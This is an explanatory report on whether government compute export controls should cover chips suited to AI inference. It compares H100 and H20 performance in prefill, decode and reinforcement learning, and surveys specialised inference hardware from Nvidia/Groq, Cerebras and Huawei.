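# Should compute controls target inference hardware as test-time scaling grows?

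## What compute controls are and why inference has become an issue

Compute controls are government rules that limit who can obtain or use the computing power that artificial intelligence (AI) runs on. The best known are the United States' export controls on AI chips, which since October 2022 have restricted what companies such as Nvidia and AMD can sell to China. The officials who wrote them were thinking mainly of training, the very large calculation that produces an AI model, and judged chips mostly by how fast they do arithmetic. Since then, AI developers have found that a finished model performs better when it computes for longer over each answer. Running a finished model is called inference. It makes different demands on a chip, and some chips that count as slow under the export rules are good at it. Governments therefore have to decide whether to control those chips as well.

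### Accelerators, training and inference

AI models like those behind ChatGPT consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and instructions for combining them with a user's text. A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all the work consists of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Ordinary processors do this too slowly to be practical, so AI companies use accelerators, chips with thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. In most accelerators, stacks of fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common accelerators, and Google's TPUs are another family.

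Training sets a model's weights. The chips run a batch of text through the model and compare its prediction for each next token with the actual one. They then work backwards through the calculation to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjust every weight slightly. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. Thousands of chips work on the same model at once and constantly exchange their corrections, so training benefits from fast arithmetic and fast links between chips.

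AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) defines inference as running a trained model to generate outputs in real-world applications. Policy analyst Venkat Somala points out in *Ban the H20* that inference needs only the forward pass of the calculation, with no backward pass or weight updates. It can also run on small, scattered groups of chips that would be of little use for training a leading model. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and for every token the chip has to fetch the weights and a record of the earlier tokens from memory. The rate at which data moves from memory often limits speed more than the chip's arithmetic does. A chip with modest arithmetic speed and fast memory can therefore be poor for training but good for inference.

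### Test-time compute

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering. A model that answers a hard competition mathematics problem immediately may produce 300 tokens. If it first works through the problem, trying steps, checking them and starting again, it may produce 15,000 tokens and use roughly fifty times as much compute. A developer can also run the same model 64 times and keep an attempt that passes some check. If each attempt has a one in twenty chance of being right, the attempts are independent and the check never errs, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. The gain is smaller in practice because real attempts tend to share the same mistakes and many questions have no reliable check. The model's weights are the same in every case, so all of the improvement comes from inference.

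OpenAI turned the first method into a product with o1, a "reasoning" model that it released in September 2024. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, OpenAI's engineers showed that o1 performed better when it had more time, and so more computing power, to work on a question. DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, then produced a comparable model with a fraction of the compute. This worried American officials because it suggested that inference had become a source of capability and that a Chinese laboratory could exploit it quickly.

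Inference has also become part of training. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives a model a task, has it generate many answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The adjustment uses the same backward calculation as ordinary training, but the earlier steps are mostly inference, and a reasoning model can generate thousands of tokens per attempt. Developers also use inference to produce synthetic data, which is text that one model generates for another to learn from. Somala describes a loop in which a reasoning model generates good training data, the data improve the next base model, and that base model becomes a better reasoning model. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, concluded in 2025 that chips suited to inference had become critical to building frontier models, whereas previously they had mattered mainly for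 serving customers.

### How an export control works

An export control bars people from sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without the government's permission. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of these rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a code. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090.

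Whether an export needs a licence depends on both the item and its destination. Nvidia can ship a listed chip to a customer in Texas without a licence, but it must apply to BIS for one to ship the same chip to Shanghai. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, beyond the reach of a purely domestic law, so BIS relies on "foreign direct product" rules. As BIS explained in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), these rules extend American jurisdiction to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or tools.

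Some licence requirements depend on how the chips will be used. Since 2022 an exporter has needed a licence to send even chips not covered by entry 3A090 to China if it knows they will go into a "supercomputer", which BIS defines by the total computing power inside a given space.

BIS reviews each licence application under the policy it has announced for that kind of item and destination. Under a presumption of approval, the exporter can expect a licence unless officials find a problem. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its facts. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the exporter persuades them to make an exception. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first of the AI chip rules, BIS applied a presumption of denial to most applications to send advanced AI chips to China. This works much like a formal ban, partly because companies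 stop applying. When BIS moved some chips to case-by-case review in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that exporters are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

### Why governments chose chips

BIS gave mostly military reasons for the first rule. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons, to speed up military decisions, and to monitor its citizens. Those reasons explain why Washington wanted to slow Chinese AI, but not why it restricted chips, when AI also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people.

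AI Frontiers traces the choice to scaling laws, the observation that AI models improve as developers train them with more computation. If the trend held, a country without the best chips would fall behind however good its researchers were. Washington could also withhold chips more easily than algorithms, which appear in published papers, or data, which can cross a border in seconds. A large data centre needs tens of thousands of chips, all of which have to be made and shipped. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* adds that the supply chain for advanced chips was concentrated in the United States and a few allied countries, which gave American officials several chokepoints to use. In 2023 BIS described its targets as "key gateway items" that Chinese entities would need but that China did not make. That last condition matters a good deal for inference, because refusing to sell a chip achieves less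 when the buyer can get a tolerable substitute at home.

The controls' stated aims have always covered more than training. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS wrote that China sought advanced chips for the "development and deployment" of AI models, and deployment is inference. But BIS measured chips by narrower criteria. According to CSIS, the 2022 rule assumed that AI capability came from raw parallel processing power and the ability to link many chips together, which fairly described training at the time. IFP similarly points out that the controls date from a period when inference played only a small part in developing frontier models.

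The controls may have limited Chinese inference anyway. AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models but might have made those models harder to offer at scale. DeepSeek, for example, had to restrict access to its service after releasing its R1 reasoning model, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. But AI Frontiers also cited press reports that as many as 80% of China's AI chips may have been sitting unused, which points to badly run data centres as much as to a shortage.

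### Limits on hardware and laws on models

Export controls restrict chips before they are used, mostly regardless of which model the buyer plans to run. Other laws instead place duties on a model's developer once training has used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act sets such a threshold for general-purpose models.

Inference can escape both kinds of control. A hardware limit misses it when officials measure the wrong property of the chip. A law that counts training operations misses it because the law does not count any of the computation a model performs for its users. One rule can also combine the two approaches. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 but never enforced, expanded controls on chips and added controls on the weights of AI models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial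 Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

### The rules since 2022

American hardware controls have changed repeatedly in four years:

- **October 2022:** BIS lists advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, and requires a licence to send them to China.
- **October 2023:** BIS rewrites the measures that define a controlled chip and extends the licence requirement to dozens more countries.
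- **December 2024:** BIS adds high-bandwidth memory, the component that supplies accelerators with data, when companies sell it separately.
- **January 2025:** BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and announces in May that it will not enforce it.
- **April 2025:** The government informs Nvidia that sales to China of the H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits, fall under the supercomputer restrictions.
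- **January 2026:** BIS moves Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China.
- **November 2026:** BIS requires licences for chips bound for data centres anywhere that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, and formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The latest step deals with remote access to chips. A Chinese company that cannot import an accelerator can rent one in a third country, and BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop such arrangements from circumventing the limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the licence requirement applies once the computing power on offer passes a set total, counted in total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of arithmetic speed. This matters for inference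 because a data centre could offer many chips with fast memory and modest arithmetic speed before reaching that total.

### The question

Should governments control chips that are weak for training but strong for inference, and if so, by what measure? Roughly speaking, these chips are slow at arithmetic or have slow links to other chips, but they have fast memory, which matters most for inference.

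Even someone who thinks controls should target inference hardware may find no good threshold for doing so. Chip designers adjust to whatever threshold the rules set, and CSIS recounts how Nvidia met the 2022 limits by selling China versions of its leading chips with slower links between chips. A threshold low enough to prevent this may also catch chips that nobody thinks dangerous. BIS has so far given memory speed a limited role. Since January 2026, a chip has had to stay under ceilings on both total DRAM bandwidth and total processing performance (TPP) to qualify for case-by-case review. The bandwidth ceiling affects how officials treat a licence application, but whether a chip needs a licence at all still depends on its arithmetic speed and size.

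The case for controlling inference chips is that inference can now add to a country's AI capabilities. A country with plenty of these chips can get more out of its existing models by running them for longer, and it can generate the practice answers that the next models learn from. It can also run large numbers of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and use some of them for AI research, where Somala thinks even a small early lead could compound. On this view, a rule that blocks training chips but allows inference chips lets through much of the capability it was meant to withhold. Delay also weakens controls, because old chips stay useful for inference much longer than for training, and no later rule can recall the ones China has already bought.

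Opponents can accept most of this and still reject controls on inference chips. Commercial chatbots and translation services rely on inference, so these controls would affect a lot of ordinary trade. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) accepts that American companies should not sell advanced AI technology to the Chinese military, but calls cutting them off from the entire Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". Officials in the second Trump administration have made similar arguments. When BIS relaxed its policy on the H200, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in a BIS statement that selling the chip under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". American companies might also lose sales for little benefit if Chinese companies can run their models on the chips they own and the ones Huawei makes. Chatham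 House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware will not by themselves prevent China from developing advanced AI.

Somala treats the long life of old chips as a reason to act before the stock grows, but a sceptic can use it to argue that the stock is already large enough to make a new control pointless. Settling this requires estimates of how much capability a given amount of extra inference adds and how much of that inference China could obtain without American chips.

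## What limits a chip when it trains and when it answers

Four resources can limit an AI chip. Arithmetic speed is the number of multiplications and additions it performs each second. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data it can move to and from its memory each second, and memory capacity is the amount of data that memory can hold. Interconnect bandwidth is the amount of data it can exchange with other chips each second. The resource that reaches its limit first sets the speed of the whole job, so which of two chips is faster can depend on the job. Nvidia's H100, which has needed an export licence for China since 2022, does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, but the H20 has slightly higher memory bandwidth.

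### Pre-training

Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per weight, or parameter: one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about four. Because all the text in a batch is available at once, the chip can load a block of weights from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens before loading the next block. This keeps memory traffic per operation small, so arithmetic speed usually limits how fast a single chip can train.

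Pre-training also uses a lot of memory. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, estimates that training a 13-billion-parameter model might take 40 GB for the weights, 100 GB for the optimiser's records and about 2.5 TB for intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Running the same model takes 26 GB for the weights, plus memory for stored context.

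Developers divide this load over thousands of chips, which makes the links between chips matter. They usually keep many copies of the model, each on its own group of chips, and give each copy a different part of the batch. After every step, the copies have to combine their corrections to stay identical. Erdil (2025) points out in *Inference economics of language models* that inference avoids this communication, because copies that only answer questions have no corrections to share and need no contact with one another once each has received its requests.

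The corrections for a 70-billion-parameter model come to 140 GB at 16 bits each. If eight chips hold each copy, each chip handles 17.5 GB per step. Erdil puts an H100's bandwidth to other servers at 50 GB a second. Sending that share once therefore takes about a third of a second, which is tolerable when a step lasts several seconds. On a link a hundred times slower it would take 35 seconds, and the chips would spend most of their time waiting. Link speeds vary widely. Blablová and Rahman (2025) report in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Nvidia's NVLink, which connects chips inside a server, carries up to 900 GB a second, against 64 GB for the common PCIe 4.0 standard.

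The H20 has fast NVLink too, so its main weakness for pre-training is slow arithmetic. A developer would need nearly seven H20s to match the peak arithmetic of one H100, and every additional chip must also exchange corrections with the others. Pre-training on H20s is therefore slow and expensive, but possible. IFP cites Tencent's reports as evidence that the company may have trained its Hunyuan-Large model on them.

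### Prefill and decode

Inference has two stages. In prefill, the model reads the user's prompt. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time.

Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, liken prefill to training, because the chip has all the input tokens at the start and can process them together. It reuses each weight for the whole prompt, so arithmetic runs out first. Two operations per parameter per token give an upper limit on speed:

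**prefill tokens per second ≤ arithmetic speed ÷ (2 × number of parameters)**

The approximation is good for prompts of ordinary length. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, found in simulations that memory bandwidth matters more for very short prompts, where each weight is used for too few tokens, and for very long ones, where more of the computation goes to relating tokens to one another.

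During prefill the chip also builds a record that it needs for decode. A language model relates each new token to the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention, which uses two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. Recomputing these lists at each step would waste a lot of computation, so the chip keeps them in memory as the key-value cache, or KV cache. The cache grows with every token of the prompt and the answer.

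In decode, each token depends on the one before it, so the chip reads all the weights and the KV cache again at every step and uses each weight only once. The limit is therefore:

**decode steps per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per step**

Decode makes poor use of a chip's arithmetic units because memory delivers data too slowly to keep them busy. An 8-bit weight takes up one byte, and the chip performs two operations with it. According to *LLM inference speed of light* (2024), an H100 can do about 590 operations in the time its memory takes to deliver that byte. *FengHuang* (2025) calculates that the Qwen3 model needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation in decode as in prefill. Ma and Patterson report that the mismatch between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has grown. Between 2012 and 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold, while their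 memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

### One model on two chips

Suppose a company runs a dense 70-billion-parameter model, one that uses every weight for every token. In 8 bits, the weights occupy 70 GB. alpha-one-index's *AI Data Center GPU Specifications* lists the H100 at 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an account by engineers at the Chinese company Ant Group, lists the H20 at 4.0 TB/s and 296 trillion.

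When decoding a single answer with a negligible KV cache, the H100 can run at most 3,350 ÷ 70, or about 48, steps a second, and the H20 about 57. In prefill, each token needs 140 billion operations, so the H100 can read at most about 14,100 tokens a second and the H20 about 2,100.

Which chip finishes first depends on the request. When a reasoning model reads a 1,000-token problem and writes 15,000 tokens of working, the H100 needs about 313 seconds at these limits and the H20 about 263, nearly all of it decode. For a 300-token summary of a 30,000-token document, the H100 needs about 8 seconds and the H20 about 19, of which 14 go to reading the document. Test-time scaling shifts work towards requests of the first kind. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that reasoning workloads spend a larger share of their time in decode, where KV-cache traffic and memory bandwidth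 constrain them more.

An operator can use different chips to read the prompt (prefill) and write the answer (decode). Many services already run the two stages on separate servers and send the KV cache from one to the other, so a company with a few fast chips can use them for prefill and use chips like the H20 for decode.

### Many answers at once

Serving one user at a time would leave most of either chip idle, so operators run many answers together in a batch. The chip reads the weights once per step and applies them to every answer. Each extra answer adds arithmetic but no reading time, so it adds almost no time to the step until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading.

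Erdil's formula for that break-even point, at 8 bits, is arithmetic speed divided by twice the memory bandwidth. It comes to about 295 answers at once for the H100 and 37 for the H20. Above 37 answers, the H20 can produce no more than about 2,100 tokens a second, so each reply slows as more users are added. The H100 is still limited by its memory there, and its output keeps rising. It overtakes the H20 at about 44 answers and can reach 14,100 tokens a second with a batch of 300, nearly seven times the H20's maximum. *SPAD* found the same pattern in simulation, where its proposed decode chips were slower than an H100 at a batch of 256.

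Large batches slow each reply, however, because every user waits for the whole batch to take its step. A company that sells fast responses will therefore run smaller batches than one that processes documents overnight.

### The KV cache

The calculation so far leaves out the KV cache, which takes up memory capacity and bandwidth. Each answer in a batch has its own cache, so the chip cannot share one read among several users. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that attention during decode stays limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size.

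How To Scale Your Model calculates that Llama 3 70B, Meta's dense 70-billion-parameter model, needs about 160 kilobytes of cache per token in 8 bits. An answer with 8,192 tokens of context therefore needs about 1.3 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so after loading the weights it has room for about 7 such answers. An H20 has 96 GB and room for about 19. Neither chip alone can reach the batch sizes in the previous calculation, because each runs out of memory first. Operators get around this by spreading the model over several chips, and eight H100s have room for more than 400 of these answers.

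The textbook adds the time for reading the caches to the time for handling the weights, and the table applies this formula to both chips. The batch is the number of answers processed together on the group of chips that shares one copy of the model. The figures exclude communication time within the group.

| Answers in the batch | H100, no KV cache | H20, no KV cache | H100, 8,192-token context | H20, 8,192-token context |
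|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 57 | 47 | 56 |
| 32 | 1,530 | 1,830 | 950 | 1,130 |
| 64 | 3,060 | 2,110 | 1,380 | 1,240 |
| 256 | 12,250 | 2,110 | 2,070 | 1,240 |

*Upper limits on output, in tokens per second per chip.*

With the cache included, the H100 overtakes the H20 in batches of about 51 answers instead of 44, and in batches of 256 it is only about 1.7 times as fast, down from nearly six times. Longer contexts help the H20 further, and by the same formula it is faster at every batch size once each answer has more than roughly 50,000 tokens of context.

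That result assumes the model uses ordinary attention, which some of the best Chinese models do not. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores a compressed cache and does extra arithmetic to make up for it. Somala says this cuts the cache by more than 90%, which makes short and medium contexts depend more on arithmetic, but that long contexts remain limited by memory. Erdil concludes nearly the opposite, that such models tend to become limited by arithmetic precisely when contexts are long.

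Erdil's formulas make his view the more convincing one for the H20. For DeepSeek-V3, they imply about 512 operations for every byte of cache the chip reads, if the cache is stored in 8 bits. The H100 can do 590 operations per byte, so its arithmetic and bandwidth are nearly in balance. The H20 can do only 74, so arithmetic limits it long before bandwidth does. Ant Group's experience with DeepSeek-R1 on H20s fits this. When its engineers moved attention from 16-bit to less demanding 8-bit arithmetic, output rose by 16.9% at a batch of 56 per chip but gained little at small batches.

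### Mixture-of-experts models and the links between chips

Like DeepSeek-V3, most large models now also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which much of the network is divided into blocks called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts and uses 8 for each token. This design greatly reduces the arithmetic per token, but the chips must still store the whole model.

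Different answers in a batch use different experts, so the chips read most of them. If the experts are chosen at random, Erdil's formula for the expected share read is 1 − (1 − 1/32)ᵇ for a batch of b answers. That share is about 3% for one answer, 64% for 32 answers and 96% for 100. At 100 answers, the chips read almost the entire model but do only about a thirty-second of the arithmetic that a dense model of the same size would need. Compared with the dense example, memory bandwidth therefore remains the limit up to much larger batches, and the H20's slow arithmetic matters less.

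Spreading a model's experts over more chips requires more communication. A large mixture-of-experts model does not fit on a single chip, so at every layer the chips have to send tokens to whichever of them holds the right expert. Zhang and colleagues tested how widely to spread the experts of DeepSeek-R1. With 8 answers per chip, spreading them over 32 H20s gave 293 tokens a second per chip, compared with 278 over 16, because each chip had fewer experts to read. With 32 answers per chip, using 32 chips gave 585 tokens a second per chip, compared with 675 using 16. About half of the traffic stayed on the fast links inside each server with 16 chips, but only about a quarter did with 32.

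Decode speed also depends on latency, the time each message takes to arrive. Decode messages are small and frequent, and Ma and Patterson argue that latency matters more than interconnect bandwidth for this kind of traffic. Erdil reaches a similar view using a simplified model in which an operator spreads a dense model over many chips to produce one answer as fast as possible. Latency between chips then takes up much of each step, and the maximum speed rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth. The H20's 19% advantage in memory bandwidth would therefore make the fastest possible answer only about 6% faster.

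### Is the H20 better for inference?

Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, said that the H20 was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models, and IFP later repeated the 20% figure. Nvidia had only product samples when Patel and colleagues wrote, so their number probably came from the chip's specifications. It is close to the ratio of the chips' memory bandwidths, 4.0 to 3.35. Somala gives the H20 20% higher peak output and 25% lower delay between tokens at low batch sizes.

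The claim is plausible for decode with few answers at a time. The clearest evidence that arithmetic speed hardly matters there is LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), which compares a 141 GB version of the H20 with Nvidia's much newer B300 on a 1.6-trillion-parameter model. The B300 has about 45.6 times the peak arithmetic speed at the precisions each chip used, but only 1.67 times the memory bandwidth. With one answer running, the B300 produced 383.7 tokens a second and the H20 produced 271, a ratio of 1.42. The H20's software had been heavily tuned, so an untuned system would probably show a larger gap.

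The H20 does worse against the H100 on busy services. Zhang and colleagues got 16,500 input tokens and 5,700 output tokens a second from a server of eight H20s running DeepSeek-R1, and found that arithmetic speed limited the chip at larger batches. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a comparable test on H100s with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture. Eight H100s read 50,302 tokens a second from prompts of similar length, about three times as many as the H20s. They wrote 22,282 tokens a second from shorter prompts, or 17,373 in a simulation closer to the Ant Group set-up, which is three to four times the H20s' output. These ratios are still far from a 20% lead for the H20, though they are rough, because the H100 test used 72 chips for decode and the H20 test 16, and the H20 engineers had to keep response times within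 limits.

Memory can still matter a great deal. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, but it has 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB and 43% more bandwidth. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* records a peak of 1,376 tokens a second per chip, and its *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* records 2,965. When each user must get 50 tokens a second, the figures are 74 and 982. Some of that gap must come from software, since the H200 tests included other programs and ran as late as May 2026, three months after the H100 tests ended. Memory capacity probably explains some of it too, because the model needs about 670 GB in 8 bits, which fits on a server of eight H200s but not on one of eight H100s.

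Real chips also fall well short of the limits in the worked example. Erdil assumes that a well-run H100 sustains about 70% of its peak arithmetic speed and 75% of its peak bandwidth. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) found that such simple estimates differed from measured H100 times by 43–75% in prefill and 35–47% in decode, largely because a decode step at small batch sizes includes fixed overhead that neither bandwidth nor arithmetic speed accounts for. The estimates are therefore better for comparing chips than for predicting their actual performance.

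The H20 beats the H100 when a service generates long answers for a few users at a time (decode at small batches), and its advantage can extend to larger batches when contexts are long and the model uses ordinary attention. The H100 is much better at reading prompts and at serving large numbers of users cheaply, so the H20 is not better for inference in general.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning involves both kinds of work. Generating the attempts is mostly decode, and updating the weights afterwards puts similar demands on the chips to ordinary training.

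Training on a token takes about six operations per parameter, while generating it takes about two. But generation uses the chip's arithmetic capacity less fully. Somala says that GPUs typically reach about 10% of their peak arithmetic speed when generating tokens, against 30–50% in training. At those rates, generation takes between half and about five-eighths of the total chip time if the developer trains once on every attempt. The share rises if the developer discards many attempts or uses another model to grade them. It falls if the developer runs large batches, which is easier here than in a chatbot because no user is waiting for a reply. Large batches also suit the H100, so the H20 will not necessarily be the better chip for generation either, although the long contexts of reasoning models favour the H20.

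Reinforcement learning most resembles inference in how little its chips need to communicate. The attempts are independent, so the groups of chips that generate them don't need to exchange data with one another. They send back finished text, perhaps 60 kilobytes for an attempt of 15,000 tokens, and receive new weights after each adjustment.

Suppose a generating site has an internet connection of 10 gigabits a second, far slower than the links inside an AI data centre. Sending it the 70 GB of weights for the model in the worked example takes 56 seconds. If each attempt runs to 15,000 tokens at 30 tokens a second, a round of generation lasts more than eight minutes, so the transfer adds about a tenth to it. The site can avoid the delay by continuing with the old weights while the new ones arrive, though the model then trains on slightly outdated attempts. Pre-training over the same connection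 would be impractical, because each copy of the model would need nearly two minutes to send its 140 GB of corrections after a step that took seconds.

This tolerance shrinks when attempts are short or adjustments are frequent, because there is less time to complete the transfers in the background. Larger models also take longer to send, and a trillion-parameter model in 8 bits would need more than 13 minutes on that connection. Chips that share one copy of the model still need fast links, especially for a mixture-of-experts model, and so does the cluster that adjusts the weights. A developer can therefore keep its fastest chips in one well-connected cluster for the adjustments and leave generation to H20s in several other places. Export limits based on arithmetic speed would make that cluster harder to build but would restrict the H20 sites much less.

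## How inference chips differ from training chips

A chip designer has a fixed amount of silicon, power and money to divide between arithmetic, memory and links to other chips. Most accelerators on sale in late 2026 divide it so that the chip can both train and run models. Specialised designs give up much of one capability to get more of another.

### General-purpose GPUs and the cut-down H20

Nvidia's general-purpose GPUs combine a very large processor with several stacks of HBM. Changing only the memory can make such a chip better at inference. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, but six stacks of a faster type of HBM instead of five stacks of an older type, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

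Nvidia's current generation is Rubin, which it sells mainly in the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs that Nvidia lists as in full production. A Rubin GPU does 8-bit arithmetic nearly nine times as fast as an H100 but has only 5.7 times the memory bandwidth. Nvidia aimed for 22 TB/s of bandwidth but now lists 19.2 TB/s. SemiAnalysis had expected the first chips to reach about 20 TB/s because memory makers were struggling to hit the required speed.

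Using a general-purpose GPU for only one kind of work is costly, because small-batch decode leaves most of its arithmetic units idle and prefill leaves much of its HBM bandwidth unused. But the owner can move the same chip between training and serving as needs change.

The H20 uses the same die as the H100, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). Nvidia kept the fast memory and the 900 GB/s links but cut the chip's arithmetic performance. The specifications in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* put the H20 34% below the H100 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 85% below it in the 8-bit matrix arithmetic that AI models use. Few H20s now reach the Chinese customers Nvidia made them for. Exports need an American licence, and IFP reported in December 2025 that Chinese regulators had also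 banned imports.

### Chips that keep the model in SRAM

SRAM is memory built into the processor. Data travels only a tiny distance, so bandwidth can be very high. But SRAM takes up a lot of silicon, so a chip can hold very little of it.

Groq, a start-up founded by a former Google TPU engineer, built its language processing unit (LPU) around this tradeoff. In December 2025, Nvidia took on Groq's engineers and licensed its technology. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026) gives an unconfirmed price of $20 billion. According to Nvidia, the resulting Groq 3 LPU has 500 MB of SRAM and 150 TB/s of bandwidth, nearly eight times the bandwidth of a Rubin GPU but less than a five-hundredth of its memory.

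StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* (2026) compares LPUs to an assembly line. Software divides the model into stages and places the weights for each stage on a group of chips, where they stay. Only intermediate results move between groups, whereas a GPU has to fetch the weights from HBM at every step. The software also schedules every transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle, so the chips spend no time coordinating transfers as they run. When a batch contains only one or a few answers, the messages are very small, and coordinating them on an ordinary network could take longer than sending the data.

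Nvidia sells the LPUs in a rack of 256 called the Groq 3 LPX. It announced full production in August 2026, with the cloud company Nebius as the first to adopt the rack. Samsung makes the chips, so Nvidia does not have to use its scarce production slots at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its GPUs, as ServeTheHome points out. The LPU also does not need HBM.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran Gemma 4 31B, a dense model with 31 billion parameters, on an LPX system. Nvidia reported that the system generated a median of 3,431 tokens a second with 100,000 tokens of context. A single Rubin GPU could perform at most about 620 decode steps a second with that model at 8-bit precision. Nvidia says the LPX result is four times the speed of the nearest alternative, but StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* cautions that Nvidia's system was private and not yet released,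 while the competing figures came from services already open to customers.

Cerebras, an American company, takes the SRAM approach further by making one processor out of an entire silicon wafer. Each of its new WSE-3 Turbo wafers has 44 GB of SRAM and 43.2 petabytes a second of bandwidth, and its CS-4 rack holds three of them. According to Futurum Group's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* (2026), Cerebras planned to start shipping the rack in the third quarter of 2026. Memory capacity is still a problem, because a trillion-parameter model in 8 bits would need 23 wafers, or eight racks. TechInsights' *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* also found that the previous generation performed fewer operations per watt and per unit of silicon than the leading GPUs.

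### Chips for reading prompts

Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic and relatively little memory bandwidth, so a prefill chip can use cheaper memory than HBM. In 2025 Nvidia announced a prefill chip, the Rubin CPX, with the GDDR memory found in graphics cards. StorageReview concluded that the LPX had replaced it, and Nvidia's current list of Vera Rubin racks does not include it.

Huawei did bring a prefill chip to market, the Ascend 950PR. The research group Epoch AI reports that it was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, with 128 GB of memory at 1.6 TB/s. Epoch AI thinks this memory is close to LPDDR, a cheap low-power type. A second version, the 950DT, uses the same processor dies with 144 GB at 4 TB/s and was due in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI attributes the split to a shortage of HBM as well as the needs of the two stages. Huawei can use more readily available memory on the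 chips that read prompts and save its HBM for the chips that write answers.

Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by much more in arithmetic than in memory. Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times the 4-bit arithmetic speed of Huawei's 950DT but only twice its memory bandwidth. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT costs $20,000 and the B300 $40,000, and at those prices both offer the same bandwidth per dollar. Google has split its newest TPU generation into a training version, the 8t, and an inference version, the 8i.

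### Dividing one request between two kinds of chip

Disaggregated serving runs different parts of a request on different chips, as many services already do with prefill and decode. Nvidia does this with two very different chips by pairing Vera Rubin NVL72 racks with Groq 3 LPX racks, and its Dynamo software routes the work between them.

The simplest arrangement separates prefill from decode. The Rubin GPUs process the prompt, build the KV cache and send it to the LPX once per turn of the conversation. The LPUs then generate the whole answer, so they need enough memory to hold all of the model's weights and the cache.

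Nvidia has a second arrangement for very large models that splits decode itself. Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own. StorageReview measured seven large open mixture-of-experts models and found that the feed-forward parts held 95% to 99% of each model's weights. These parts stay the same size however long the conversation gets, while the KV cache used in attention keeps growing. The Rubin GPUs therefore keep the cache in HBM and do the attention, and the LPUs do the feed-forward work from SRAM.

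This arrangement moves little data at a time, but very often. DeepSeek-R1 represents a token as 7,168 numbers between layers, or about 14 kilobytes in 16 bits. These have to travel to the LPUs and back at each of its 61 layers, for every token. Nvidia is aiming for around 400 tokens a second per user for large models, which leaves 2.5 milliseconds per token, or about 41 microseconds per layer in a 61-layer model. The attention, the feed-forward work and both trips have to fit in that time, so the two kinds of rack have to be close together, with very fast and predictable links.

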